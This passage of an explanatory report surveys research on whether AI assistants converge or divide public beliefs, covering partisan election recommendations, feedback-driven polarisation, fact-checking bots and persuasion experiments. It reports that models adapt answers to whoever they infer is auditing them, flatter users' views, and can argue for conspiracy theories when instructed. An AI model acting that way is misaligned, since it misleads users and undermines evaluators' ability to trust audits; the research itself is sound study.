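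The results can also go out of date quickly. Timoneda had collected the abortion conversations with Grok 3 five months earlier. Grok 3 tailored its answers to both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3 tailored its answers only to conservatives. If refusals count as neutral answers, the two versions' overall averages are 5.1 and 4.7, so a test that reported only the average would have missed most of the change.

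### Two assistants and 479 elections

AI assistants could divide the public by giving different answers, even if none of them adjusted its answers to a user's politics. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in each of 479 American races. It told them to name one candidate without hedging, let them search the web, and asked about every race three times.

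According to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the study, GPT chose a major-party candidate in 1,111 of its 1,437 answers, and 97% of those candidates were Democrats. Grok did so in 1,038 answers, and 92% were Republicans. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

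This is a striking difference between two products that people use for similar purposes, but two advisers could agree on everything the candidates had said and done and still recommend different ones. The difference in sources is more relevant to shared reality. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%, alongside non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. People who read the two products' reasons for their recommendations would probably have come across different facts about the same candidates.

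The researchers queried the models through their APIs. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. But Сизов (2026) reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later got the apps to make largely similar recommendations with simple prompts. Parikh also suggested that the same leanings might affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. That is plausible, because an assistant has to choose what to search for before it answers such a question, but the study didn't test it.

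The leanings may depend partly on the search results. When the researchers turned searching off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok declined all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one led Grok to decline so often.

### The centrifugal alignment spiral

If people in different political camps choose different assistants, which researchers call political sorting, their feedback could push those assistants further apart without anyone intending it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral" in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). For example, if slightly more conservatives than liberals use one assistant, and its developer trains the next version on users' ratings, its answers become a little more conservative.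 More conservatives then prefer it, some liberals leave, and the next round of ratings is even more lopsided.

The spiral requires people's politics to affect which assistant they choose, and there is good evidence that this happens. In an experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems, then chose one to help them with questions where they could earn money for correct answers. Some participants saw the systems' names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in the later, paid one, so paying for correct answers did not eliminate it. 71% of participants went back to a system they had preferred before, although that may have been because they thought it was better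 or were used to it.

The second requirement is that feedback from a political audience changes a model's answers to new questions. To test this, the researchers trained two identical copies of a small model on simulated feedback. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight possible answers. Each simulated user preferred the answer most popular in their party, according to Pew surveys, and rejected the least popular one. Training then made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

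The researchers gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. They repeated the whole procedure five times with each of three models. The two copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats. The Qwen copies also diverged on whole subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, such as foreign policy, but the copies of the other two models did so less consistently.

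Some of the divergence could be due to chance, since two copies trained on the same feedback may also end up slightly different. Researchers got an idea of how much in an experiment with an even smaller model, where they gradually replaced each copy's partisan audience with a sample of the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | New questions that the two copies answered differently |
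|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With fully pooled feedback, the copies differed only in the random draws used in their training, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough measure of chance. Nearly all of the original 31.9% therefore seems to come from the difference in audiences. However, the researchers ran each condition only once, with one model.

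#### When small differences grow

To see what happens over many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four assistants, each with a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The assistants start close to the centre. In each round, every user picks an assistant, and the chance of picking a given one is proportional to *e*^(−α × distance), where distance is the political gap between user and assistant. The larger α is, the more users care about politics when they choose. Each assistant then moves according to

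new position = *z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*

Here *z* is the assistant's current position and *f* is the average position in its users' feedback. η measures how strongly the developer responds to feedback, and λ measures how strongly the developer pulls the assistant back to the centre. In the main simulations, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01, so an assistant at 0.10 whose users averaged 0.20 would move to 0.104.

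The simulated assistants moved apart, and those that began slightly to the left or right generally stayed on that side. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between assistants, or gave them all the same pooled feedback, the effect largely disappeared.

But the spiral doesn't always start. While the assistants are still near the centre, the equations imply that one at position *z* attracts users who average about 0.41α*z*, because the typical user is 0.41 away from the centre. The assistant keeps moving outwards only if

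0.41α > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, α has to be above about 2.9 for small differences to grow. The researchers estimated α from the choice experiment, but the result depends on how far apart people thought the systems were. Their four estimates were roughly 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the main simulations used 4. By this rough calculation, small differences would shrink under the other three estimates, unless habit or something else kept people with the assistant they already used.

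#### How far the results carry over to real assistants

The training experiments were a deliberate stress test. Real audiences are much more mixed than the study's 90-to-10 split, and commercial models are far larger than the ones it tested. The simulated users were also more uniform than real people. If 55% of Democrats gave one answer to a survey question and 45% gave another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. With gentler training, the two copies differed on only 3% to 4% of the new questions.

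The survey questions were mostly about attitudes, so even the largest divergence in the study was in opinions. A model that learns to favour one party's opinions may also pick up that party's factual beliefs, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't test whether users would notice the differences training produced and switch assistants because of them, which the spiral requires too.

Companies disclose little about how they use ratings from users, so outsiders can't tell whether any real assistant is in such a spiral. A spiral could explain Grok's shift between versions 3 and 4.3, but so could a decision by its developer. A company can balance the feedback on its own models fairly easily, but balancing it across the industry is harder because Grok's users don't rate Claude's answers and rival companies are reluctant to share their data. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference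 datasets and independent audits, but note that someone would still have to decide whose preferences the common feedback should represent.

A single assistant could also serve both camps by learning to answer them differently. The researchers trained one copy of each model on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Afterwards, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. This might keep users from leaving for a partisan rival, but the division would be harder to see because everyone would be using the same product.

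### Choosing a fact-checker from one's own side

If assistants from both camps report the same facts, it matters less for shared reality that people choose the ones that match their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking bots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had instructions to express its side's principles. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, discussed them with a bot and then rated them again.

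All participants used both bots in the first experiment and chose one in the second. Preliminary research also suggests that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok for fact-checks rather than Perplexity, a more neutral assistant.

Participants trusted false headlines less and true ones more after using either bot, and the bot's politics made little difference to how far they followed it. The main exception was that their trust in true headlines favouring their political opponents rose less when the bot was also on the opponents' side. Participants also followed the bots when the bots were wrong or inconclusive.

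These results suggest that people can use politically opposed assistants and still move towards the same facts. But the study's design made agreement more likely, because the two bots shared a model, began their answers with a verdict, and had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Two assistants with different training and no such instructions could give opposite verdicts. Since people also followed the bots' mistakes, the two camps could then move apart. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* is more pessimistic, citing research suggesting that users prefer chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed.

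### Assistants built for one side

Some developers want their assistants to differ politically from others. Elon Musk's company xAI promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, and the right-wing social network Gab says it built its assistant, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles. Encyclopedias began to divide politically before assistants did. Andrew Schlafly founded Conservapedia in 2006 as a conservative alternative to Wikipedia, and in 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, whose articles Grok writes. Opponents can read a partisan encyclopedia's public articles and point out mistakes, but nobody except the user sees the answer an assistant gives in a private chat.

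Making an assistant consistently partisan has proved difficult. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots. Arya gave purely left-leaning answers 12 times as often as purely right-leaning ones. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, but 40% of its answers were still purely left-leaning. The figure was 80% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always presented both sides. The article suggests that Grok was trained on much the same text as its rivals, or even on their answers. If so, a developer that wants a different worldview has to counteract most of its model's training data.

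Such scores are imprecise. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models partly adapt their answers to whoever they infer is testing them, so a test of political bias also measures sycophancy. The result also depends on the task. Grok 4.3 leaned left more often than right on the Post's policy questions, while Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly recommended Republicans a few months later. The difference could be due to the newer version, the web searches or the requirement to name a candidate.

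Developers can still steer a model on particular subjects. On transgender rights, Grok's answers in the Post's test were purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts on X and treated them as guidance when answering divisive questions. An owner could change what millions of people hear about one subject without retraining the whole model to be partisan.

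People disagree about whether it would be good to have a choice of AI assistants with different politics. Andrew Hall, quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, sees the appeal, because no single company would seem to be dictating its values to everyone, but he worries that people would pick an AI that only told them what they already believed. The Manhattan Institute warns that politically diverse systems could worsen polarisation, and wants assistants to be accurate on facts and neutral on lawful differences of values. Both concerns would be easier to address if assistants differed in their values but reported the same facts, as mainstream ones largely do already. Grok's answers to climate sceptics show that values and facts are not always easy to separate.

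### Assistants shaped by states

Governments can make answers differ between countries. Timoneda notes that China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit anything that endangers national unity. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, must follow these rules in China. Its model nevertheless gave the scientific consensus on climate change in Timoneda's audit, and 70% of its answers in the Post's test made only arguments that are left-leaning by American standards. Neither test concentrated on subjects that matter to the Chinese authorities, so the results don't show how the model handles them.

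Chatbots' restrictions can also depend on the language of the question. In research by Urman and Makhortykh that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot declined to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, but only 19% in English. The figures don't show whether Google was responding to political pressure or being cautious. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports more broadly that models tend to reflect the views of the companies and countries that build them, and that the language of the question also affects their answers.

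If everyone in a country uses assistants that follow the same official line, this kind of censorship may make their beliefs more alike, including any false ones, and move those beliefs further from what people believe abroad. An assistant that declines to answer can still spread the official line indirectly, because it sends people to other sources, which are likely to repeat that line where the state controls most of the media.

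## The case that assistants bring beliefs closer together

Most of the assistants in Timoneda's audit gave climate sceptics and climate believers the same facts. If hundreds of millions of people ask assistants that do this, their beliefs could move closer together. In early 2026 the journalist Dylan Matthews and the philosopher Dan Williams each argued that assistants are likely to have this effect.

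### Converging and diverging media

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews sorts communication technologies into converging media, which bring people's beliefs about the facts closer together, and diverging media, which drive them further apart. Matthews thinks media usually cause divergence by giving people more varied accounts of the world than they could get before.

The printing press is the classic example. When scribes copied books by hand, most of their labour went into preserving existing texts. Printing let Lutherans spread their ideas on a larger scale than earlier heretics could. It also let scholars compare several texts and notice where they contradicted each other, a point Matthews takes from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. The Catholic Church could eventually print as much as the Lutherans, but it couldn't stop readers from comparing texts.

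American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed the news on NBC, ABC or CBS, and in the mid-1970s 75% still did. With only two competitors, each network had little to gain from being different, which can win viewers for a channel that has dozens. The three networks settled on a similar approach and relied heavily on official sources.

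According to Matthews, social media brought divergence back because algorithms show each user a different selection of posts. Milli and colleagues (2024), whose audit Asia Times quotes, found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts attacking the other side, compared with a newest-first feed. Hostile posts can be accurate, so this is better evidence about affective polarisation than about factual divergence.

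The From Arse to Elbow blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) disputes the whole scheme. Early presses were expensive, the English state soon took control of them, and cheap printed books did not circulate in large numbers for about a century. American parties began to polarise in the 1970s, long before social media, while the three networks still dominated the evening news. Matthews concedes that the press alone could not convert peasants who mostly couldn't read. A medium's effect seems to depend on who owns it, what it costs and what the law allows, as well as on the technology. If so, whether assistants bring beliefs together or drive them apart could depend on who owns them.

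### Why assistants might converge

Matthews gives two reasons to expect convergence. Developers train their models on very similar text, so the models are unlikely to disagree deeply about something as basic as what a picture shows. An assistant is also a central system that treats users much the same until they give it context, whereas a social media feed is personal from the start. Few people give an assistant enough context to change its answers much, and about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information, according to an internal OpenAI study that Matthews cites.

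Matthews's main example is the shooting of Renee Good in Minneapolis. (He gives the year as 2025, but MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Renee Macklin Good* confirms it was 2026.) The investor Paul Graham, a critic of Donald Trump whom many on the tech right respect, commented on the killing on X, and conservatives attacked him in the replies. One person asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run over the agent who shot her. Grok said she had not, citing the image and eyewitness testimony. Another asked whether the agent was justified in using lethal force, and Grok said he was not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, perhaps with a few more caveats.

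The example is striking because Grok belongs to Elon Musk, whose followers made up much of the hostile audience. The answers were also public, so they could create common knowledge, which a private chat cannot.

However, the exchange doesn't show what anyone believed after reading Grok's answer. Whether the agent was justified, which the models agreed on, is also as much a matter of opinion as of fact. Grok can behave differently too, and has told some climate sceptics that warming is mostly natural. Matthews's own main reservation is sycophancy, though he suspects it leads only a minority of users into delusion, after very long conversations.

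### More influence for experts

Williams builds on Matthews in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He writes that "whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it", meaning that assistants built on large language models (LLMs) shift influence over public opinion back towards experts.

According to Hvylya, Williams starts with the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued a century ago that the modern world was too vast for citizens to understand first-hand. Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" to gather and explain the facts. Western countries partly followed his plan after the Second World War by expanding their civil services and science agencies and by making journalism a profession. Social media then weakened these institutions. Williams thinks it helped populists more by exposing voters to widespread views that elites had kept out of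 the mainstream, and by making it easier to organise around those views, than by spreading fake news.

Williams expects assistants to restore experts' influence because they avoid some of experts' failings. A public health official cannot answer every worried parent individually, and may sound condescending to those she does answer. An assistant can respond to each parent's doubts for as long as the parent likes, without making them feel looked down on. This could help explain why, in some experiments, conversations with assistants have weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

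A test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, using questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, gives Williams's argument some support. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, which matters because more American adults read those summaries than use chatbots.

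Companies also have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, points out that developers build mainly for businesses, and lawyers, bankers and consultants have little use for a model that gets facts wrong. Work to improve accuracy for these customers also benefits a person who asks about vaccines. But a law firm will complain about an invented court case and will never see what the model tells someone else about an election. The commercial pressure for accuracy is therefore stronger on facts that professionals check than on political ones, where an individual user may prefer an answer that agrees with her.

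### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026). He used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. He had language models play the part of users and discuss 61 policy questions with the main chatbots. He gave half of these simulated users opinions based on the survey and gave the other half no instructions.

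He found that every chatbot pushed people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pushed towards the centre-right, so most people moved right but conservative hardliners moved towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed about as hard towards the centre-left, so most people moved slightly left and those on the far left moved towards the centre.

The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch didn't observe anyone changing their mind, but calculated each new opinion as a weighted average:

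new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

For any two users, this means that

gap after = 0.8 × gap before + 0.2 × gap between the answers they got

If both users get the same answer, the formula brings them 20% closer, whatever the answer is. If a chatbot repeats each user's opinion back, the gap stays the same. The gap grows only if the two answers are further apart than the users were. The formula therefore builds in most of the convergence, and the simulation in effect tested how much the chatbots' answers varied from user to user.

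Under the same formula, beliefs can also move apart if people in different camps use different assistants. Suppose, for illustration, that Grok's answers sit at 0.4 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and another assistant's at −0.4. A hardliner at 1 who uses Grok moves to 0.88, and one at −1 who uses the other assistant moves to −0.88, so they get closer. But two centrists who start at 0 and use different assistants move apart, to 0.08 and −0.08.

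Rosen-Birch objects most strongly to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science*, but that study tested models told to persuade people, and estimated how far a model built for persuasion could shift their opinions. It gives no reason to think that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot answers. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model talking to another can stand in for a person, since models tend to be agreeable. This objection matters less if Burn-Murdoch's calculation used only the simulated users' starting opinions, as his description implies.

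He also complains that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. Simulated users who stated an opinion gave the chatbots something to agree with, so some sycophancy may have affected the answers. But a weighted average can't represent people becoming more certain of what they already think, as real people did when they talked to validating chatbots in Rathje's experiments.

The blogger at From Arse to Elbow concluded, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the survey data exaggerated the differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a chatbot that appears to moderate extremists may be moving people away from ordinary party positions. The simulated public also remained polarised after the nudges, with no large group in the middle.

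A simulation of this kind can't show whether real people would raise these subjects with an assistant, which assistant they would choose, how much they would believe it, whether they would still believe it a month later, or what they would have read instead. And most policy questions are about opinions, so people could move closer together on all 61 while still disagreeing about the facts.

Burn-Murdoch also found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general public to believe that elections are rigged or that vaccines cause autism. The chatbots almost never agreed with such claims. This finding is more relevant to shared reality than the previous one, and it does not depend on the formula.

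### Chatbots as fact-checkers on X

Posts on X record what happens when people use assistants to settle disputes. Anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and for part of 2025 many did the same with a bot run by Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from February to September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. In a third comparison, *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading models 1,000 claims that users had submitted since May 2026 and asked them to rate each on a five-point scale from True to False.

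| Comparison | Same verdict | One says true, another false |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity bots, 2025 posts | 52.6% | 13.6% |
| Perplexity on posts Grok had judged true, early 2026 | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| Perplexity on posts Grok had judged false, early 2026 | 79.8% | 20.2% |
| Five leading models, 997 claims, 2026 | 37% (all five) | 3% (at least two of the five) |

The rows measure different things. Wack and Warren's comparison leaves out posts that Grok judged partly true and claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve, so every remaining disagreement counts as a contradiction. The Lenz figures use a stricter definition of agreement, because "True" and "Mostly True" count as different verdicts and one model with a different verdict breaks the consensus. On 40% of the claims, the models differed by only one step on the scale.

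The 3% figure also overstates how often two people would get opposite answers. Five models form ten pairs, and at most six of those pairs can set "True" against "False". Two people who picked different models at random would therefore get contradictory verdicts on no more than about 2% of the claims. Lenz has an interest in the subject, since a fact-checking service is more useful if assistants disagree, and its headline figure is that the models failed to reach a consensus on 63% of claims. But the detailed results support Matthews more than that figure does. Grok gave the same verdict as Gemini on 76% of claims and as Claude on 74%, while GPT agreed with Gemini and Claude less often, so Grok didn't stand out despite its political reputation.

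Disagreement is probably more common on X than in the Lenz test, because the Lenz software rewrote each claim to remove the emotional and ambiguous wording that is common in posts on X. Breaking news is even harder to fact-check, because models have little reliable text in common about an event that happened an hour ago. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reported on a study in which Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the conflict.

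Human fact-checkers are not a perfect standard either. On 100 posts in *@Grok Is This True?*, they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, while the Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%. Wack and Warren cite later figures, based on 188 posts, in which the rates were nearly equal. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

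These bots may also reduce general doubt by confirming true claims, which most fact-checking does not do. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true. Community Notes, the system in which X users attach corrections to posts, cannot display a note confirming that a post is right. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked about had a visible note, and *Asking Grok* (2026) also found limited overlap between the two systems.

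Several things limit how much agreement this creates. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers usually had to trust the answer without one. Bobek and colleagues found that the bot's answers often reach only small audiences, so they are hardly common knowledge even though anyone can read them. Republicans also tend to ask Grok, while Democrats tend to ask Perplexity. When Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, responses to Grok's split along party lines when participants knew Grok had written them, but responses to Perplexity's did not.

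### Shared mistakes and missing voices

Even if assistants bring beliefs closer together, people may converge on something false. Models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made correlated errors on forecasting questions. Search tools can also cause shared errors, because different assistants may find the same bad website.

This happened before the 2026 midterms with the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man ran and built with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on nonprofits' voter guides at first, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) reports that several of the site's errors reappeared in chatbots' answers.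 Werdmuller describes the site as an attempt to influence chatbots, while Chua sees no malicious intent. Either way, a voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's could have seen them agree because both drew on the same page.

Shared sources can be partisan as well as mistaken. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on election questions and found that 48.2% of 168 answers cited websites that look like local newspapers but have political backers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sources, so it benefits if people worry about unreliable ones, but the share is still large.

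A source that many people share can spread mistakes quickly, but it can also correct them quickly. The British charity Full Fact found that several models were wrong about a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned Green Party video. After it published fact-checks of both, all of those models gave correct answers. This kind of correction requires somebody to notice the mistake and publish the truth where the models will find it.

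Some mistakes last longer because almost all respectable people make them. Matthews, who doesn't idealise the era of network television, recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble. Viewers shared a picture of the country, but politicians, diplomats and other official sources had largely supplied it, and opinions outside a narrow range seemed suspect.

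Assistants could narrow opinion in a similar way. The blogger at From Arse to Elbow argues that assistants express conventional wisdom, and that some ideas now on the fringe will turn out to be right. He thinks assistants will probably make unusual views marginal, even if most people's opinions don't become more alike. Williams accepts that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that assistants might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. Unlike a newscast, an assistant can give people the best case against the consensus, but only if they suspect there is one and ask for it.

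### A common source in a few companies' hands

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks chatbots could become a default source of factual answers within a decade. He compares them with Wikipedia, which people distrusted at first and many now treat as authoritative (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*). He expects errors to become rarer as companies connect their models to search engines, documents and data. Narayanan uses "truth oracle" to mean a source that people treat as settling a question, and a Pew survey found that 10% of Americans already use chatbots this way.

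Narayanan predicts that people will take "virtually all" straightforward factual questions to chatbots, including who is running for office. That would leave journalists with contested questions, storytelling and reporting that is open about its point of view. His election example is a weak one, because ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri in the Post's tests. But his forecast covers the next ten years, and he says the change is neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

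Narayanan's main worry is the power AI companies have over publishers. Publishers need chatbots to reach readers more than an AI company needs any one publisher, so they may have to license their journalism for less than it is worth. He wants journalists to have a say in how the companies design their algorithms, through a body like the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. He also suggests that a broad coalition of publishers and independent creators could push for a tax on AI and social media companies.

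A few companies with a common source would also have power over the public. The three television networks could leave a story out, but everyone could see what they broadcast, and rivals or critics could object. A company can change which sources its assistant prefers without announcing it, and each user sees only her own answers. ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell sharply after the Post raised the issue, which suggests that such changes can happen quickly. That change probably helped voters, but a company could demote an accurate source just as easily.

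### When each effect would dominate

The weighted average in the Financial Times simulation is too simple to predict real opinions, but it shows the most important point, which is that beliefs converge when people accept answers that differ less from each other than their beliefs did. Several conditions affect whether that happens.

| | Convergence is more likely if... | Divergence is more likely if... |
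|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | people get much the same answer to the same question | answers exaggerate the views that people already hold |
| Choice of assistant | people in all camps use the same few assistants | each camp or country has its own |
| Subject | the fact has a long published record | the fact is new, local or obscure |
| Uptake | all camps believe the answers about equally | one camp believes them and another rejects them |
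| What assistants replace | people used to rely on personal feeds | people used to rely on the same news |

Some developers are working on personalisation that would undermine Matthews's argument. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes "personalized alignment", in which a model learns a user's values, tastes and background knowledge and repackages information to suit them. Such an assistant would no longer be a central system that treats everyone alike. It could still give everyone the same facts and vary only the examples and tone, so its effect on shared beliefs depends on what developers let it adjust.

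The number of competing assistants could also grow, and governments may add to it. Matthews's explanation of why three television networks sounded alike implies that dozens of assistants would have reason to sound different. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) reports that partisan and state-aligned organisations already run much of the fact-checking in polarised countries. If assistants from rival camps relied on rival fact-checkers, they could contradict each other even on questions an independent observer could easily settle.

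Both effects may also be small. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits. An assistant's answers about politics won't do much to change the beliefs of someone who never asks for them. People who do ask could converge on some questions and diverge on others. Two neighbours might come to agree that vaccines don't cause autism, which thousands of consistent documents support, but still get contradictory accounts of a shooting that morning.

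## Whether people's beliefs follow what assistants say

Assistants can bring beliefs together or drive them apart only if their answers change people's minds. Researchers have mostly tested this by having people talk to a chatbot during an online survey. The chatbot usually has instructions to persuade them, which everyday assistants don't have, so these experiments are better evidence of how far beliefs can move than of how far they normally do.

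### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

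Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the user's opinions, age or politics added less than half a point on average, although it could still divide people by giving them different facts.

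*Nature* published Lin and colleagues' experiments on elections the same month. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually achieve, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

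In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) concludes from the two studies that AI "will soon exert unprecedented influence over human beliefs". But Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Researchers also paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an assistant.

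### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims were naturally more convincing than false ones, people's readiness to believe assistants would usually be good for shared reality. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true claims have this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how much participants' belief changed on a 100-point scale.

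| Model | After it argued for the theory | After it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no consistent difference between arguing for conspiracies and arguing against them, except when GPT-4o had to be accurate. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger. In the first, their trust in AI also rose more after a model misled them than after it argued against a conspiracy.

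When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on all three studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But trying to make a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. When told to use plenty of information, the newer version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg's team tested made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

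Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but had little effect on its ability to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it made little attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14 points.

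Whether truth has an advantage therefore seems to depend more on the assistant than on its users. People can't check dozens of claims during a conversation, but a developer can train or instruct a model not to make false ones. The experiments tested models that were told to mislead, so they show that a company or government could use many assistants to promote conspiracies, not that ordinary assistants do so.

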